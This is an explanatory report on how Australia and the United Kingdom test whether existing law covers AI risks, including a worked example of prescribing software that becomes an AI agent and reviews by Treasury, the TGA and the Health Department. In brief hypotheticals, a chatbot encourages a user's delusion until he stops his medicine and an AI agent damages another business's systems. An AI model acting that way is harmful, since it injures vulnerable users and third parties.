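# How governments check whether existing law covers AI risks, and when technology-neutral law fails

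## What a gap analysis is and why fast change makes it hard

A regulatory gap analysis systematically compares the harms a technology may cause with the laws, official powers and remedies already in force, and lists the regulatory gaps. A regulatory gap is a harm that policy aims to prevent or remedy but that existing law does not cover, or covers without a working means of enforcement. Since 2023, several governments have done such analyses for artificial intelligence (AI), largely because they would rather govern AI through existing laws than write a new one, and they need to know what those laws cover to justify that choice.

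Australia, the United Kingdom and Singapore have all leaned towards using existing law rather than passing a general AI statute. The British government's white paper of March 2023 asked existing regulators, such as the financial and medicines authorities, to apply five broad principles within their own sectors. According to *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, ministers also planned a central government team to watch for new developments and look for gaps. In Australia, the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) urged every agency to finish its gap analysis before the government considered any economy-wide AI law. Singapore has mostly amended individual statutes and run supervised trials. The European Union, by contrast, passed a general AI Act. By the Productivity Commission's count, jurisdictions with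 broad AI statutes produced about 35 per cent of the output of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, while those with no AI-specific law produced 49 per cent.

### Coverage and enforcement

Many harms do not reveal a gap in the law. A shop that loses its customers to a rival with better software suffers a real loss that no law compensates, but governments do not try to prevent losses of that kind. The Productivity Commission narrows the analysis further by counting only the extra risk that AI brings compared with a world without it. People forged images and manipulated politics before AI, but AI lets them do so at lower cost and on a larger scale. The Commission would have regulators address that increase rather than treat the whole problem as new.

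What remains after this sifting falls into two groups. In a coverage gap, no legal rule applies to the conduct or the harm. British law offers an example: software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A chatbot marketed for "wellbeing or emotional support" probably falls outside the definition, as Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, points out, whatever it does to a vulnerable user. In an enforcement gap, a rule does apply, but no body has the remit, powers, information or staff to enforce it, or the victim cannot use it. (A regulator's remit is the set of sectors, conduct and powers that statute gives it.)

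The law firm AWO, working for the Ada Lovelace Institute, devised a way to tell gaps in coverage from gaps in enforcement. Its lawyers asked the same five questions about each of three invented cases. Two concern coverage: whether the decision-maker must consider any legal requirement in advance, and whether the injured person has a right to redress. The other three concern enforcement: whether a regulator would be likely to step in, whether the person could find out about the harm and prove it, and whether they could use their right in practice. For an AI system that allots shifts to workers, AWO rated the right to redress "medium" but using it "impractical", because the worker would have to bring a civil claim or go to an employment tribunal. For a bank's mortgage software, the right was good, and it was usable because the customer can complain to a free ombudsman. An analyst who read only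 the statutes would have found some legal right in both cases and missed most of the difference between them.

Having more regulators does not necessarily help. The American legal scholar Buzbee describes a "regulatory commons", in which so many regulators could address a harm that each has reason to leave it to the others, even when the public widely recognises the problem. AI is a likely example, since one system may concern the privacy, consumer, financial and medical authorities at once.

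### The usual steps

Governments follow no common manual, and some exercises skip or merge parts of the work, but the full procedure has five steps.

1. List the harms. The Productivity Commission would have reviewers start from how people use AI now, or probably will in the near future, and note which parties could influence the outcome.
2. List the laws and the regulators. This list is usually longer than expected. The Australian Department of Health, in *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), named privacy law, consumer law, the law on therapeutic goods and the regulation of health practitioners, all of them outside the programme statutes it had set out to review, and state and territory law besides.
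3. Match the two lists, harm by harm, and mark where no rule applies or where it is unclear whether one does.
4. Judge whether each match is adequate, which includes asking whether anyone can enforce the rule.
5. Recommend a response. The Productivity Commission ranks the options: first clearer guidance, better enforcement or amendments to existing law, then a new law that names no technology, and an AI-specific law only as a last resort.

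The fourth step is the weakest. Bank supervisors can audit whether a bank is sound by checking its ratio of capital to risk against a required minimum, but no comparable number exists for the adequacy of law about AI, so reviewers describe it in words. AWO graded protections from "poor" to "good". The Australian Department of Health repeated the government's view that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" and concluded that its own statutes would probably need only "minor and technical amendments". Both statements can be true, since those statutes mostly run programmes such as subsidised medicines and electronic health records, but neither specifies how much unaddressed harm would have been too much.

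Counting the documents that mention a risk does not show whether the law addresses it adequately, because a document can mention a risk and do nothing about it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) goes further than counting. It compares the risks and sectors mentioned in U.S. federal documents with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is, and identifies where the two diverge. This is a good way to choose where to look for gaps, but it also cannot show whether the law is adequate.

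### Four problems that follow technical change

Governments have to repeat a gap analysis because technology keeps changing. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) studied why, using cases from railways to genetic testing. She found that legal problems after a technical change take four forms, and each can appear in a gap analysis.

New conduct creates pressure for new rules. Railways killed and maimed so many workers that the United States Congress required particular safety equipment in 1893. Sometimes people instead ask the state to subsidise a technology or make it easier to use.

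The first kind of gap that lawyers notice is uncertainty about how old rules apply. In vitro fertilisation made the word "mother" ambiguous, because one woman could now supply the egg and another bear the child. Earlier drafters had no reason to say which of them the law meant. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children, the appeal court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property.

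Some rules clearly apply but cover too much conduct or too little. American disability law barred employers from discriminating against people with a current impairment. Once genetic tests could predict a disease years ahead, an employer could reject a healthy applicant because of a disease she might develop, and the statute, as the Supreme Court read it, probably did not protect her. Congress passed a separate act on genetic discrimination in 2008.

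Other rules become obsolete because a fact they relied on is no longer true. Some American states once let landowners claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Fencing was expensive, so the rule kept the range open. Then barbed wire made fencing cheap, and the rule no longer protected the drovers legislators had meant it to help. Bennett Moses also counts rules as obsolete when people move on to other conduct (the United States regulated copying onto digital tape in 1992, but copying moved to the internet) or when new technology makes them too costly to enforce.

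A gap analysis that finds no gap may be right. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, warns against seeing legal problems in every new technology, and notes that traffic law needed no amendment for cars with electric windows. A Massachusetts court easily accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted a typed name on a telegram.

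Bennett Moses proposes a seven-step checklist for law reformers that is in effect a gap analysis. It includes a question most governments leave out, which is whether each rule works partly because some new thing does not yet exist. This is harder to answer than whether the rule applies, because the reviewer must know what is about to become possible. She concedes that doing the whole exercise rigorously "might take a professional life-time", though experience narrows the search. With AI, the list of new things changes while the reviewers are still writing. The Australian Department of Health described its review as a record of "point-in-time perspectives", and noted that it had meanwhile become responsible for disability insurance, which any future work on AI would have to cover.

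### Neutral wording and hidden assumptions

Governments that rely on existing law usually point out that much of it is technology-neutral, meaning it is written in terms of conduct, purposes or effects without naming a particular technology. For example, a technology-neutral rule could require every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road instead of requiring anti-lock brakes. A ban on discriminating against job applicants is also technology-neutral, because it applies whether the employer uses a prejudiced manager or a biased program. Scholars disagree about how long such drafting can keep a law up to date.

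Neutral wording can still contain assumptions. The stopping-distance rule is based on the assumption that a car avoids hurting people by braking. Traffic law limits speed but not height because, as Bennett Moses observes, its drafters assumed that cars stay on the ground. A technological discontinuity is a change in what a technology can do that breaks an assumption built into existing law. A flying car would be a discontinuity even if it were slow, but a faster car is not one because speed limits already cover it.

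The equivalent for AI at present is the move from software that advises to software that acts. SCL's *When AI Acts*, an article for technology lawyers, compares a tool that drafts an email for a person to check with one that reads the inbox, writes the replies and sends them. Developers call the second kind an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using websites or software, with little step-by-step instruction.

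### A worked example: software that prescribes

Suppose an Australian company sells clinics a program for choosing medicines. In the first version, a doctor enters the patient's symptoms, the program lists the treatments a published guideline recommends, and the doctor picks one and signs the order. After an update a year later, an AI agent reads the patient's record, chooses the medicine and sends the order to a pharmacy, and the doctor receives a notice afterwards.

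Australia has detailed rules for the first version. Medical devices must be on a register kept by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the medicines and medical devices regulator, before anyone supplies them. The TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation* explains an exemption for software that meets three conditions. The maker must intend it only to provide or support a recommendation to a health professional, the maker must not intend it to replace the professional's clinical judgement, and it must not analyse medical images or signals from other devices. The maker of exempt software must still meet safety principles, and the TGA can recall the product. One of the TGA's examples of exempt software is an asthma program whose user reviews the options, selects one and signs electronically, much as our doctor does.

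The table below lists five harms and the law that addresses each. The entries simplify the law, and "uncertain" means that competent lawyers could argue for more than one answer.

| Harm | Law that answers it | Version 1: recommends | Version 2: orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in the program produces a dangerous dose | Medical device law | Covered: exempt from the register, still subject to safety duties and recall | Covered, more strictly: the exemption no longer applies |
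| Someone without authority prescribes a restricted medicine | Rules on who may prescribe | Covered: the doctor prescribes | Uncertain: is the agent's order a prescription, and whose? |
| A careless choice of treatment | Professional discipline of doctors | Covered: the doctor who signed answers for it | Uncovered as to the choice itself: no doctor made it |
| An injured patient seeks compensation | Negligence | Covered: courts know what to expect of a competent doctor | Uncertain: no settled standard for the agent's maker, and little evidence of why it acted |
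| The company misuses the patient's records | Privacy law | Covered | Covered |

Three of the five cells are worse in the second column than in the first, although Parliament has amended nothing. The two uncertain cells are examples of Bennett Moses's second problem. In the uncovered cell, the rule fits badly because professional discipline still binds every doctor, but the agent now makes the decision that discipline exists to police. A disciplinary board could still ask why the clinic switched the agent on, but that is a different question from whether this patient should have had this drug.

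Device law handles this change better because the TGA wrote its assumption about the doctor into the conditions for the exemption. When the doctor's judgement is no longer involved, the exemption ends and the stricter rules apply. The rules on prescribing and discipline rest on the same assumption without stating it, so nothing happens when it fails. The Productivity Commission wants reviewers to ask how automation might displace legislation "focused on workers or operators". A reviewer who asked this while only the first version was on sale could have predicted the changes in the last column.

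The compensation row also shows that an enforcement gap can remain after a coverage question is settled. Even if a court decides that the maker owes the patient a duty of care, the patient must still prove that the maker breached it. Smakman notes that British data protection rights entitle people to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of how an AI assistant behaved in their case. An Australian patient could face a similar obstacle.

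The coverage in the first row depends on the product being sold for medical use, because the TGA decides whether software is a medical device by the purpose its manufacturer intends. A patient might instead ask a general-purpose AI, meaning a model usable for many tasks, including ones its developer did not plan, to get the medicine online. If nobody marketed the model for diagnosis or treatment, device law may not apply at all, and the strongest cell in the table becomes a coverage gap. This gap comes from a capability, something the system can do whether or not anyone yet uses it that way, so a review that starts from present uses can easily miss it.

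### Main documents, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Country | Document |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | UK | Government white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* |
| June 2023 | Australia | Government discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* |
| July 2023 | UK | Ada Lovelace Institute, *Regulating AI in the UK*, with legal analysis by AWO |
| January 2024 | Australia | Government interim response to the 2023 consultation |
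| February 2024 | UK | Government response to the white paper consultation |
| May 2024 | Singapore | Model governance framework for generative AI |
| September 2024 | Australia | Proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI |
| October 2024 | Singapore | Amendment to election law on digitally altered images of candidates |
| March 2025 | Australia | Australian Department of Health, review of health legislation |
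| July 2025 | Australia | TGA, review of the law on medical device software |
| July 2025 | UK | Law Commission of England and Wales, discussion paper on AI and the law |
| October 2025 | Australia | Treasury, review of consumer law |
| December 2025 | UK | Ada Lovelace Institute and AWO, legal analysis of AI assistants |
| December 2025 | Australia | National AI Plan |
| December 2025 | Australia | Productivity Commission, final report |
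| January 2026 | Singapore | Model governance framework for AI agents |
| March 2026 | UK | Competition and Markets Authority, guidance on AI agents and consumer law |

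## Reading the statutes: Australia's department-by-department reviews

In Australia, officials did most of the gap analysis by reading the statutes their own departments administer and asking the public what they had missed. The work ran from 2023 to 2025. During that time the government planned general rules for high-risk AI and then dropped the plan, partly on the argument that it should finish checking existing law first.

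### From a list of laws to ten guardrails

In June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper listing the laws that already govern AI. The list includes general laws on privacy, consumer protection, competition, copyright, discrimination and online safety, and specific regimes for medicines, food, vehicles, aviation and financial services. It does not show whether the wording of these laws covers a given AI system or whether anyone can enforce these laws.

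In its interim response of January 2024, the government reported that respondents had named at least ten legal frameworks that might need amendment. It also accepted that existing laws did too little to prevent harm. A law can cover a harm and still do little to prevent it. Discrimination law covers a biased hiring program, for example, but it works mostly through complaints from people the program has already rejected.

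The government then reviewed existing law while also considering new rules for AI. The federal budget of May 2024 set aside A$39.9 million over five years for AI policy, including immediate reviews of health and aged care regulation, consumer law and copyright. In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. These organisations would have had to manage risks, control the quality of their data, test their systems before and after release, keep a human able to intervene, tell people about decisions made by AI, and let those people challenge the results. The tenth guardrail would have required an assessment certifying that they complied.

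The department also had to decide which systems were high-risk. For AI with a known purpose, officials could judge the risk from that purpose. Nobody could list the uses of general-purpose AI in advance, so the department proposed to apply the guardrails to it as a class. That would have put duties on a developer because of what its model could do, before anyone had used the model harmfully. The department did not settle which models the class would include. It also asked the public whether to amend existing statutes one at a time, pass a framework law for those statutes to draw on, or pass a single AI Act.

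InnovationAus, in *Treasury checks in on AI's consumer law impact*, reported that Treasury opened its consumer law consultation two weeks after the guardrails consultation closed and a day after the Health Department's closed. The TGA's was still open and closed five days later. Within a few weeks, the government was asking both how far existing law reached and what to add to it. Each review team could assume that another process would cover any gaps it left.

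### The reviews and what they left out

By the end of 2025 the Australian government had published three finished reviews: the Department of Health's review of health legislation (dated March 2025, published in July), the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025). The government assigned copyright issues to a reference group run by the Attorney-General's Department.

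| Review | Law examined | Written responses | Findings | Outside the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Department of Health | Six Acts on matters such as subsidised medicines, health records and aged care | 69 formal, 2 informal | 7 | Medical devices, consumer law, clinicians' professional standards, the department's own use of AI |
| TGA | The Therapeutic Goods Act and the rules made under it | 53 | 14 | Privacy, cyber security, clinical practice |
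| Treasury | The Australian Consumer Law | 53 | 6 | Financial products, new guarantees for software in general, safety standards for a wider range of services |

Most of these exclusions follow from who administers which Act. The TGA has no power over privacy, so its officials did not assess privacy law. Each exclusion is sensible on its own, and another body usually covers the subject. Difficulty arises when a single product raises several of these subjects.

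**Treasury.** Treasury reviewed the Australian Consumer Law, which bans misleading conduct, guarantees a minimum quality of goods and services, and makes manufacturers liable for unsafe goods. It published a discussion paper, held two roundtables and compared the Australian rules with those of the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore. It concluded that the law's broad principles were well adapted to AI. The problems it found were mostly in definitions.

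The law treats each purchase as either goods or services. The two carry different guarantees, and only goods carry the manufacturer's liability for safety defects. In a 2016 case against the games company Valve, the Federal Court held that software supplied online counts as goods, although some of the data bundled with it may not. Buyers may therefore have to examine an AI product component by component to work out their rights, which few could do. Treasury suggested naming digital products in the definition of goods. It rejected a third category, like the British one for "digital content", because a product that mixes hardware, software and support could then fall into three categories instead of two.

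Treasury found a similar problem in the defence that protects a manufacturer from liability for a defect that did not exist when it supplied the product. The defence made sense when the maker of a fridge gave up control of it at the sale. The maker of a smart fridge can change how it works through a later software update, and the present wording might still protect the maker if the update introduces a defect. This is an obsolete rule in Bennett Moses's sense. Treasury proposed to consider tying the defence to the moment when the manufacturer gives up control.

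These are good results, and they probably depended on a close reading of the Act. Treasury was less convincing on harms the Act had never dealt with. Some respondents worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm. The statute's definition of personal injury leaves out mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness, no court has applied the safety-defect provisions to psychological harm, and no minister has recalled a product because of it. Treasury answered that a claim might succeed in an appropriate case and that a recall might be possible in future. Both statements may be right, but neither has been tested, and Treasury still reported that the law's protections were "generally well adapted".

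On at least six questions, Treasury decided against a change because it had found, or respondents had supplied, too little evidence that one was needed. These included whether to write a safety standard for AI products, give the consumer regulator more powers, or presume in some cases that a faulty AI system had caused the consumer's loss. Reviewers need a test like this to filter out speculative concerns. But evidence that a law is failing usually comes from complaints, recalls and court cases, which exist only for products that people already use, so a capability that nobody has yet sold can rarely meet the test.

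Treasury recognised an enforcement problem. A consumer who loses money because of an AI assistant's bad recommendation may be unable to show how the assistant produced it, and the business may regard that information as a trade secret. Treasury cited a 2023 survey in which 31 per cent of consumers who had acted on a recent problem with a purchase had not yet resolved it. It replied that complex products of every kind cause this difficulty, and that a buyer who wants a refund has to show only that the product malfunctioned. Someone seeking damages has to prove causation, a heavier burden that Treasury thought appropriate. Treasury repeatedly answered that a problem was not unique to AI. That is a good reason to solve the problem with a general law, but consumers harmed by AI still face it in the meantime.

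The Australian Department of Health found that its statutes describe care as something people do. For example, Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, pays for services "rendered by a practitioner". The reviewers thought this wording was useful for now because it guards against overuse of AI in clinical care, but said Parliament might later amend it to allow approved forms of AI assistance. They found a more serious problem in the offences that protect confidential information. Some apply only when information is disclosed to or by a person, so people might use AI models to get around them.

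Only the first of the department's seven findings deals mainly with the wording of the statutes it set out to review. The other six concern national leadership, guidance for clinics, reliable public information, measurement of benefits, data and consent, and incentives for industry. Much of what respondents wanted also had little to do with programme statutes. For example, 88 per cent said a person should always make the decision or deliver the care, and 93 per cent said someone should report errors that AI makes.

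Of the three reviews, the TGA's looked most closely at how the law works in practice. As well as a written consultation, the TGA held 14 sessions with 305 participants, including clinicians, software developers and patient representatives. Like the other reviewers, its officials found legal terms that fit software badly. The Act puts duties on a "manufacturer" and a "sponsor", but many software developers did not see themselves as either. Its definition of "supply" dates from a time when therapeutic goods were mostly physical objects, and the TGA wants to check whether it covers a program that an Australian opens on an overseas server.

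In the sessions, users also reported a problem that the TGA could not have found by reading the Act. Digital scribes listen to a consultation and write the clinical notes. Their makers say they only summarise, which would keep them outside the definition of a medical device. But users said that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments that the clinician had not mentioned. The TGA concluded that scribes with this function meet the definition, need its approval, and may be on sale illegally.

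The Australian Department of Health gave medical scribes as an example of products outside the TGA's scope and suggested that the mandatory guardrails could cover them. It therefore saw a coverage gap, which calls for a new rule, whereas the TGA considered many scribes to be in an enforcement gap, which calls for inspectors. The two reviews came from the same portfolio in the same month, and the TGA's diagnosis was the better one, because it came from asking people what the product did.

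By mid-2026 the TGA had followed up by publishing guidance on when software counts as a device and naming such software among 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to the law firm Clayton Utz in *Healthcare software*. Software companies had mostly welcomed the review but asked the regulator not to stifle innovation, Rheumatology Republic reported in *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*.

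The Productivity Commission called the TGA's work "particularly rigorous" and recommended it as a template. It also listed features that future reviews could add, including which AI harms each recommended change would address, what changes a further review should consider, and who should carry it out. These are large omissions from the TGA's review. Many of its 14 findings recommend another review, more consultation or more guidance, and readers have to work out for themselves which patients remain unprotected, and from what.

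### How the reviewers treated future capabilities

All three teams expected AI to change quickly, but none of them identified capabilities that might emerge or tested the statutes against them. Treasury described its approach as forward-looking and defined "agentic AI" in its glossary, but the body of its review mentions AI agents only once, where Treasury says they may one day require reconsidering how the law attributes knowledge and intention to companies. The Australian Department of Health said it should monitor technological and professional changes.

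The TGA did more on adaptive AI. Its system assumes that software is "locked", so that the TGA can assess it once before sale and then monitor it for faults. Its officials pointed out that adaptive AI can change its own behaviour after approval, and that the law had not yet been applied to such devices. Few were on the market, so the reviewers had identified the problem in time to act. They asked for technical guidance as quickly as possible. Regulators abroad are working on one solution, in which a manufacturer gets advance approval for its planned changes and its method for testing them.

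Software that predicts how a disease will develop is in a low-risk class and is sold without independent assessment, although doctors increasingly use such predictions to decide who gets treatment. The TGA put off reclassifying it until more information is available and other countries are considering a similar change. The TGA's last finding was that Australia's framework should be "responsive and reactive" to foreign developments and specific risks, "rather than proactive".

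This makes more sense for devices than it might for other products. Excluding low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves, more than 85 per cent of the devices supplied in Australia rely on overseas certificates, so a rule that only Australia had would delay their arrival. The drawback is that Australia then depends on larger regulators to anticipate risks, which fails if they are also waiting for evidence.

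The industry department and the TGA both observed that nobody can list all the uses of general-purpose AI, but they drew opposite conclusions. The industry department concluded that the law should put duties on the model itself. The TGA, which called the uses of the various types of AI "virtually limitless", concluded that the law should ignore the type and look at the purpose the maker intends. That test does little to regulate a model that nobody markets for medical use, as in the prescribing example.

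### The argument for finishing the reviews first

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in its August 2025 interim report that the government pause all work on the mandatory guardrails until it finished its gap analyses. In *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), the law firm Allens called this advice a "stop sign" for economy-wide reform.

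By its final report in December, the Productivity Commission had raised three objections to the guardrails. First, the guardrails applied to every high-risk use, even where an existing law or a new technology-neutral one already dealt with the risk. Second, they could have covered everyday general-purpose AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, above a threshold that nobody had specified. Third, they regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, when the aim was to prevent harmful outcomes.

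The objection about duplication is strong for medical devices, because the TGA compared its own rules with each guardrail and found matching requirements for quality systems, risk management, testing and monitoring. The guardrails would have duplicated little for products without a regulator like the TGA. The TGA's comparison also weakens the objection to regulating processes, since Australia already protects patients from faulty devices largely through similar process rules.

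The objection about ChatGPT shows that the proposed class was broad, but it does not address the industry department's reason for making it broad. The Productivity Commission would allow AI-specific rules only as a last resort, and only for particular uses. Officials applying that test must be able to name the use, which the department had said it could not do for general-purpose AI.

The Productivity Commission did show how its approach can work when the harm is known. AI had made fake sexual images easy to produce, and in 2024 Parliament responded to the harm by making it a crime to distribute sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake. The offence is technology-neutral because it does not depend on how someone made the image, so it will also apply to images made with future tools.

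The economic argument is that burdensome rules, or even the prospect of them, discourage investment. The Productivity Commission relied heavily on studies of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. One found that the GDPR halved the number of new apps entering the market, and another that European firms cut the data they stored by 26 per cent relative to American firms. The Commission conceded that most of the evidence covers only the short term. Because the GDPR is itself largely technology-neutral, the studies provide evidence about heavy compliance costs but little about whether a law should name AI.

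Businesses also told the Productivity Commission that uncertainty was holding them back. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know the status and likely timing of the guardrails, and who would be legally responsible. The government could have answered these questions either by completing the rules or by dropping them.

Most participants supported the gap analyses, but they disagreed about the pause on mandatory rules. Business and industry groups generally favoured it. Westpac, one of the large banks, pointed out that extensive financial regulation already applies where banks use AI. Trade unions, child-safety organisations and AI safety groups generally opposed the pause, many of them because of the speed of AI development. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, told the Productivity Commission that it supported the gap analyses and agreed that AI-specific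 law should be a last resort, but opposed the pause, citing the pace of technological change.

The Human Technology Institute, at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed a quick, high-level gap analysis to guide reform of priority laws while work on the guardrails continued. The Productivity Commission replied that there was no way to show how guardrails designed without the gap analyses fitted with other regulation. This is a fair criticism of the 2024 draft but a weaker objection to the Institute's proposal, under which officials could have revised the draft as findings came in.

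The case for pausing also depends on how long the reviews take. The Productivity Commission asked agencies to start any missing reviews immediately and noted that the full set would cover most areas of civil and criminal law. It could name only three that were complete. The Policymaker commentary *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argued that delaying safeguards until the rest were done would expose people to significant harm.

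### The guardrails withdrawn

In the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government went further than a pause and moved away from mandatory guardrails altogether. It relied instead on what the Department of Industry, Science and Resources called "largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" in the chapter *Keep Australians safe*. Each regulator would continue to identify and manage harms in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems, share information about emerging capabilities and advise regulators, which would report any gaps in the law to it. Ministers kept the option of legislating later, and the government changed course in 2026.

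The withdrawal of the guardrails undid part of the reviews. The Australian Department of Health had expected economy-wide guardrails to help with health products outside the TGA's scope and with some risks in the use of patient data. Treasury had advised that new regulatory guidance on consumer law would be most valuable once the government had settled its approach to high-risk AI. Officials wrote both reviews while the government was still considering the guardrails. The government then published a plan without the guardrails and cited the reviews among its actions on AI harms. This left nobody specifically responsible for the problems the Health Department had expected the guardrails to help with, unless a regulator chose to take them up with the new institute.

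### Harms that belong to no portfolio

A review by portfolio can find wording in a single Act that fits AI badly, as the Treasury and TGA reviews both did with "manufacturer". The method is less reliable when a harm touches several Acts but is central to none.

If a general-purpose chatbot gradually encouraged an adult's delusion in nightly conversations until he stopped taking his medicine, he might turn to consumer law, but he would first have to establish that the chatbot is a good and that his condition counts as an injury. Device law depends on whether the maker intended a medical purpose, and this maker did not. The TGA did find that its exemption for digital mental health tools was "no longer appropriate" and needed urgent review, but that exemption covers products designed for mental health. The six health statutes regulate programmes and payments. Treasury mentioned a planned duty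 of care for digital platforms, which may help once Parliament passes it, if it covers chatbots.

Each review dealt with part of this case, and no review was set up to combine the parts. In the method's favour, the consultations did bring up the problem, since respondents told Treasury about chatbots and self-harm. Officials who publish open questions will hear about harms beyond their remit, but they can usually only ask whether their own statute happens to help.

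The same limit applies to a defect that runs through many statutes. The Australian Department of Health found offences that depend on disclosure to or by a "person". The TGA, reviewing a different Act, asked who commits an offence when an AI system does something prohibited without the knowledge of the person who deployed it. Treasury received similar questions about how to attribute a semi-autonomous system's conduct to a company. It noted that many federal statutes use the same approach and advised coordinating any reconsideration across them. The shared problem is that Australian law assigns responsibility to people and companies for what people do. This may well be the reviews' most important finding about AI agents, but no review made it a main finding because none had a mandate to examine the statute book as a whole.

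In *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, the finance industry association AFIA argued that the law's provisions on transparency and fairness sufficiently cover the risks and that the government should only keep monitoring them. The consumer organisation CHOICE disagreed, saying that consumers remain vulnerable. It cited polling in which 69 per cent of people wanted an independent third party to assess the risks of businesses' AI products before release. The law academic David Lindsay, also at the University of Technology Sydney, wanted new consumer guarantees and a separate class of digital goods.

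These positions differ more on prevention than on whether existing law covers AI. Those who think the law's main job is to compensate people and punish offenders can reasonably be satisfied with broad principles that courts will eventually apply to AI. But consumer law offers little protection before an AI system is released, and would still offer little even if Parliament changed the definition of "goods".

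Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, told the Productivity Commission that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply, and that Australia needs an overarching statute to make the others work. On this view, the departments were wrong to focus on whether their own Acts applied to AI, when the common obstacle was that neither victims nor regulators could get the information needed to use any of the Acts. The Productivity Commission replied that this is not true of all laws. The TGA is a good counterexample, since it can demand a manufacturer's evidence. Consumers cannot, as Treasury's own account of their difficulties shows.

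The government intends the AI Safety Institute to address at least part of the problem. The institute can study a model's capabilities without waiting for a complaint, and it can notice when several regulators report the same gap. But the plan gives it no regulatory powers, and the regulators that report to it look only within their own fields. If a harm falls in no regulator's field, such as when an AI agent damages the systems of a business with no connection to its user, the institute would have to find the gap itself and then persuade a minister to take it up. A 2025 survey of experts, the Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, took a more direct approach and started from the threats.

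## Asking the regulators: the United Kingdom's sector-by-sector approach

Australian officials read the statutes that their own departments administer. The British government instead asked regulators how they would deal with AI, and promised to look for any gaps between their remits. The regulators' 2024 replies are public, but it is much less clear what came of the government's promise.

### Five principles and a central team

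The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) set five principles for AI in every sector: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers decided against creating a new AI regulator and planned for existing regulators to apply the principles with the powers they already had. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to legislate after a trial period to require regulators to "have due regard" to them, but would not do so if the voluntary approach worked.

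Under the principle of contestability, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision by an AI system. But the government said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage, so anyone without a remedy under existing law would still lack one.

Ministers also chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop would face different rules from a similar one that helps diagnose patients. They described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of giving it a fixed legal definition, and argued that this would allow the framework to cover technologies nobody had foreseen.

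The UK government accepted that some risks might fall outside every regulator's remit, so it planned a central team to look for gaps. The team would keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy and record what prevented regulators from applying the principles. Ministers expected that some regulators' remits would be too narrow, their powers too weak, or their expertise lacking, so the team would look for gaps in enforcement as well as coverage. If no regulator covered a serious risk, the team would suggest a remedy, such as widening one regulator's remit. The register would also include unlikely catastrophes, such as biological threats and a future general AI that threatens humanity's existence. Australia's reviews had no equivalent because each department reviewed only its own Acts.

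The government gave self-driving cars as its example of a gap. British law keeps roads safe partly by licensing human drivers, and a self-driving car has no human driver to license. Ministers concluded that regulators could not solve this alone. They were also thinking of manufacturers, who needed clear rules before they could sell the cars, and they wanted the central team to find gaps that could "stifle AI innovation". Companies have good reason to report a missing rule that keeps their products off the market, but a missing rule that leaves people unprotected may not trouble any company.

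### The government's own finding about general-purpose AI

The white paper drew 409 written responses. Over half of respondents thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators applied them well, but most said existing routes to redress were inadequate. The UK government replied the following February in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), announcing that it had recruited a risk team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It promised to consult on the risk register, set up a steering committee with regulators by spring, and give regulators £10 million to build up their expertise. It also promised to work with them to "analyse and review potential gaps in existing regulatory powers and remits". The government did not publish the result, which would have given Britain something close to a national gap analysis.

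The reply also made an exception to the rule of regulating uses, for highly capable general-purpose AI. The government had concluded that these systems posed some of the greatest potential risks but were the least covered by existing regulation, and that their developers had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the industry. It reasoned that one model can underlie products in many sectors, so a single flaw can cause harm in all of them, and no regulator's remit fits the model. It also noted that regulators mostly apply their rules to the organisation that uses an AI system, which may be unable to examine the model inside it, and that developers do not always know what a model can do until they test it.

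The reply includes an invented example in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that a British company built on a foreign company's model. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, because the model learned from biased employment data. Equality law applies, but it is hard to hold anyone but the accountancy firm responsible under it, and the firm is the party least able to correct the model.

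Ministers thought that binding duties on these developers would eventually be necessary, and suggested choosing which ones to cover by the computing power they used in training and their models' scores on tests of risky abilities. They would not legislate until they were sure that voluntary commitments and existing powers would fall short, and that new duties would reduce the risk without unduly discouraging innovation. Meanwhile, a new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, would test models with the developers' cooperation but without regulatory powers.

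The government published all this in February 2024, before the regulators' plans were due at the end of April. It had therefore found the largest gap without those plans, by asking what general-purpose models could do and then who was responsible for them. The Australian industry department took a similar approach seven months later. The UK government also looked further ahead than the Australian reviewers. It defined AI agents and asked how people could trace an agent's actions to someone, approve them in advance or interrupt them, and it commissioned scenarios for 2030.

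### What thirteen regulators reported
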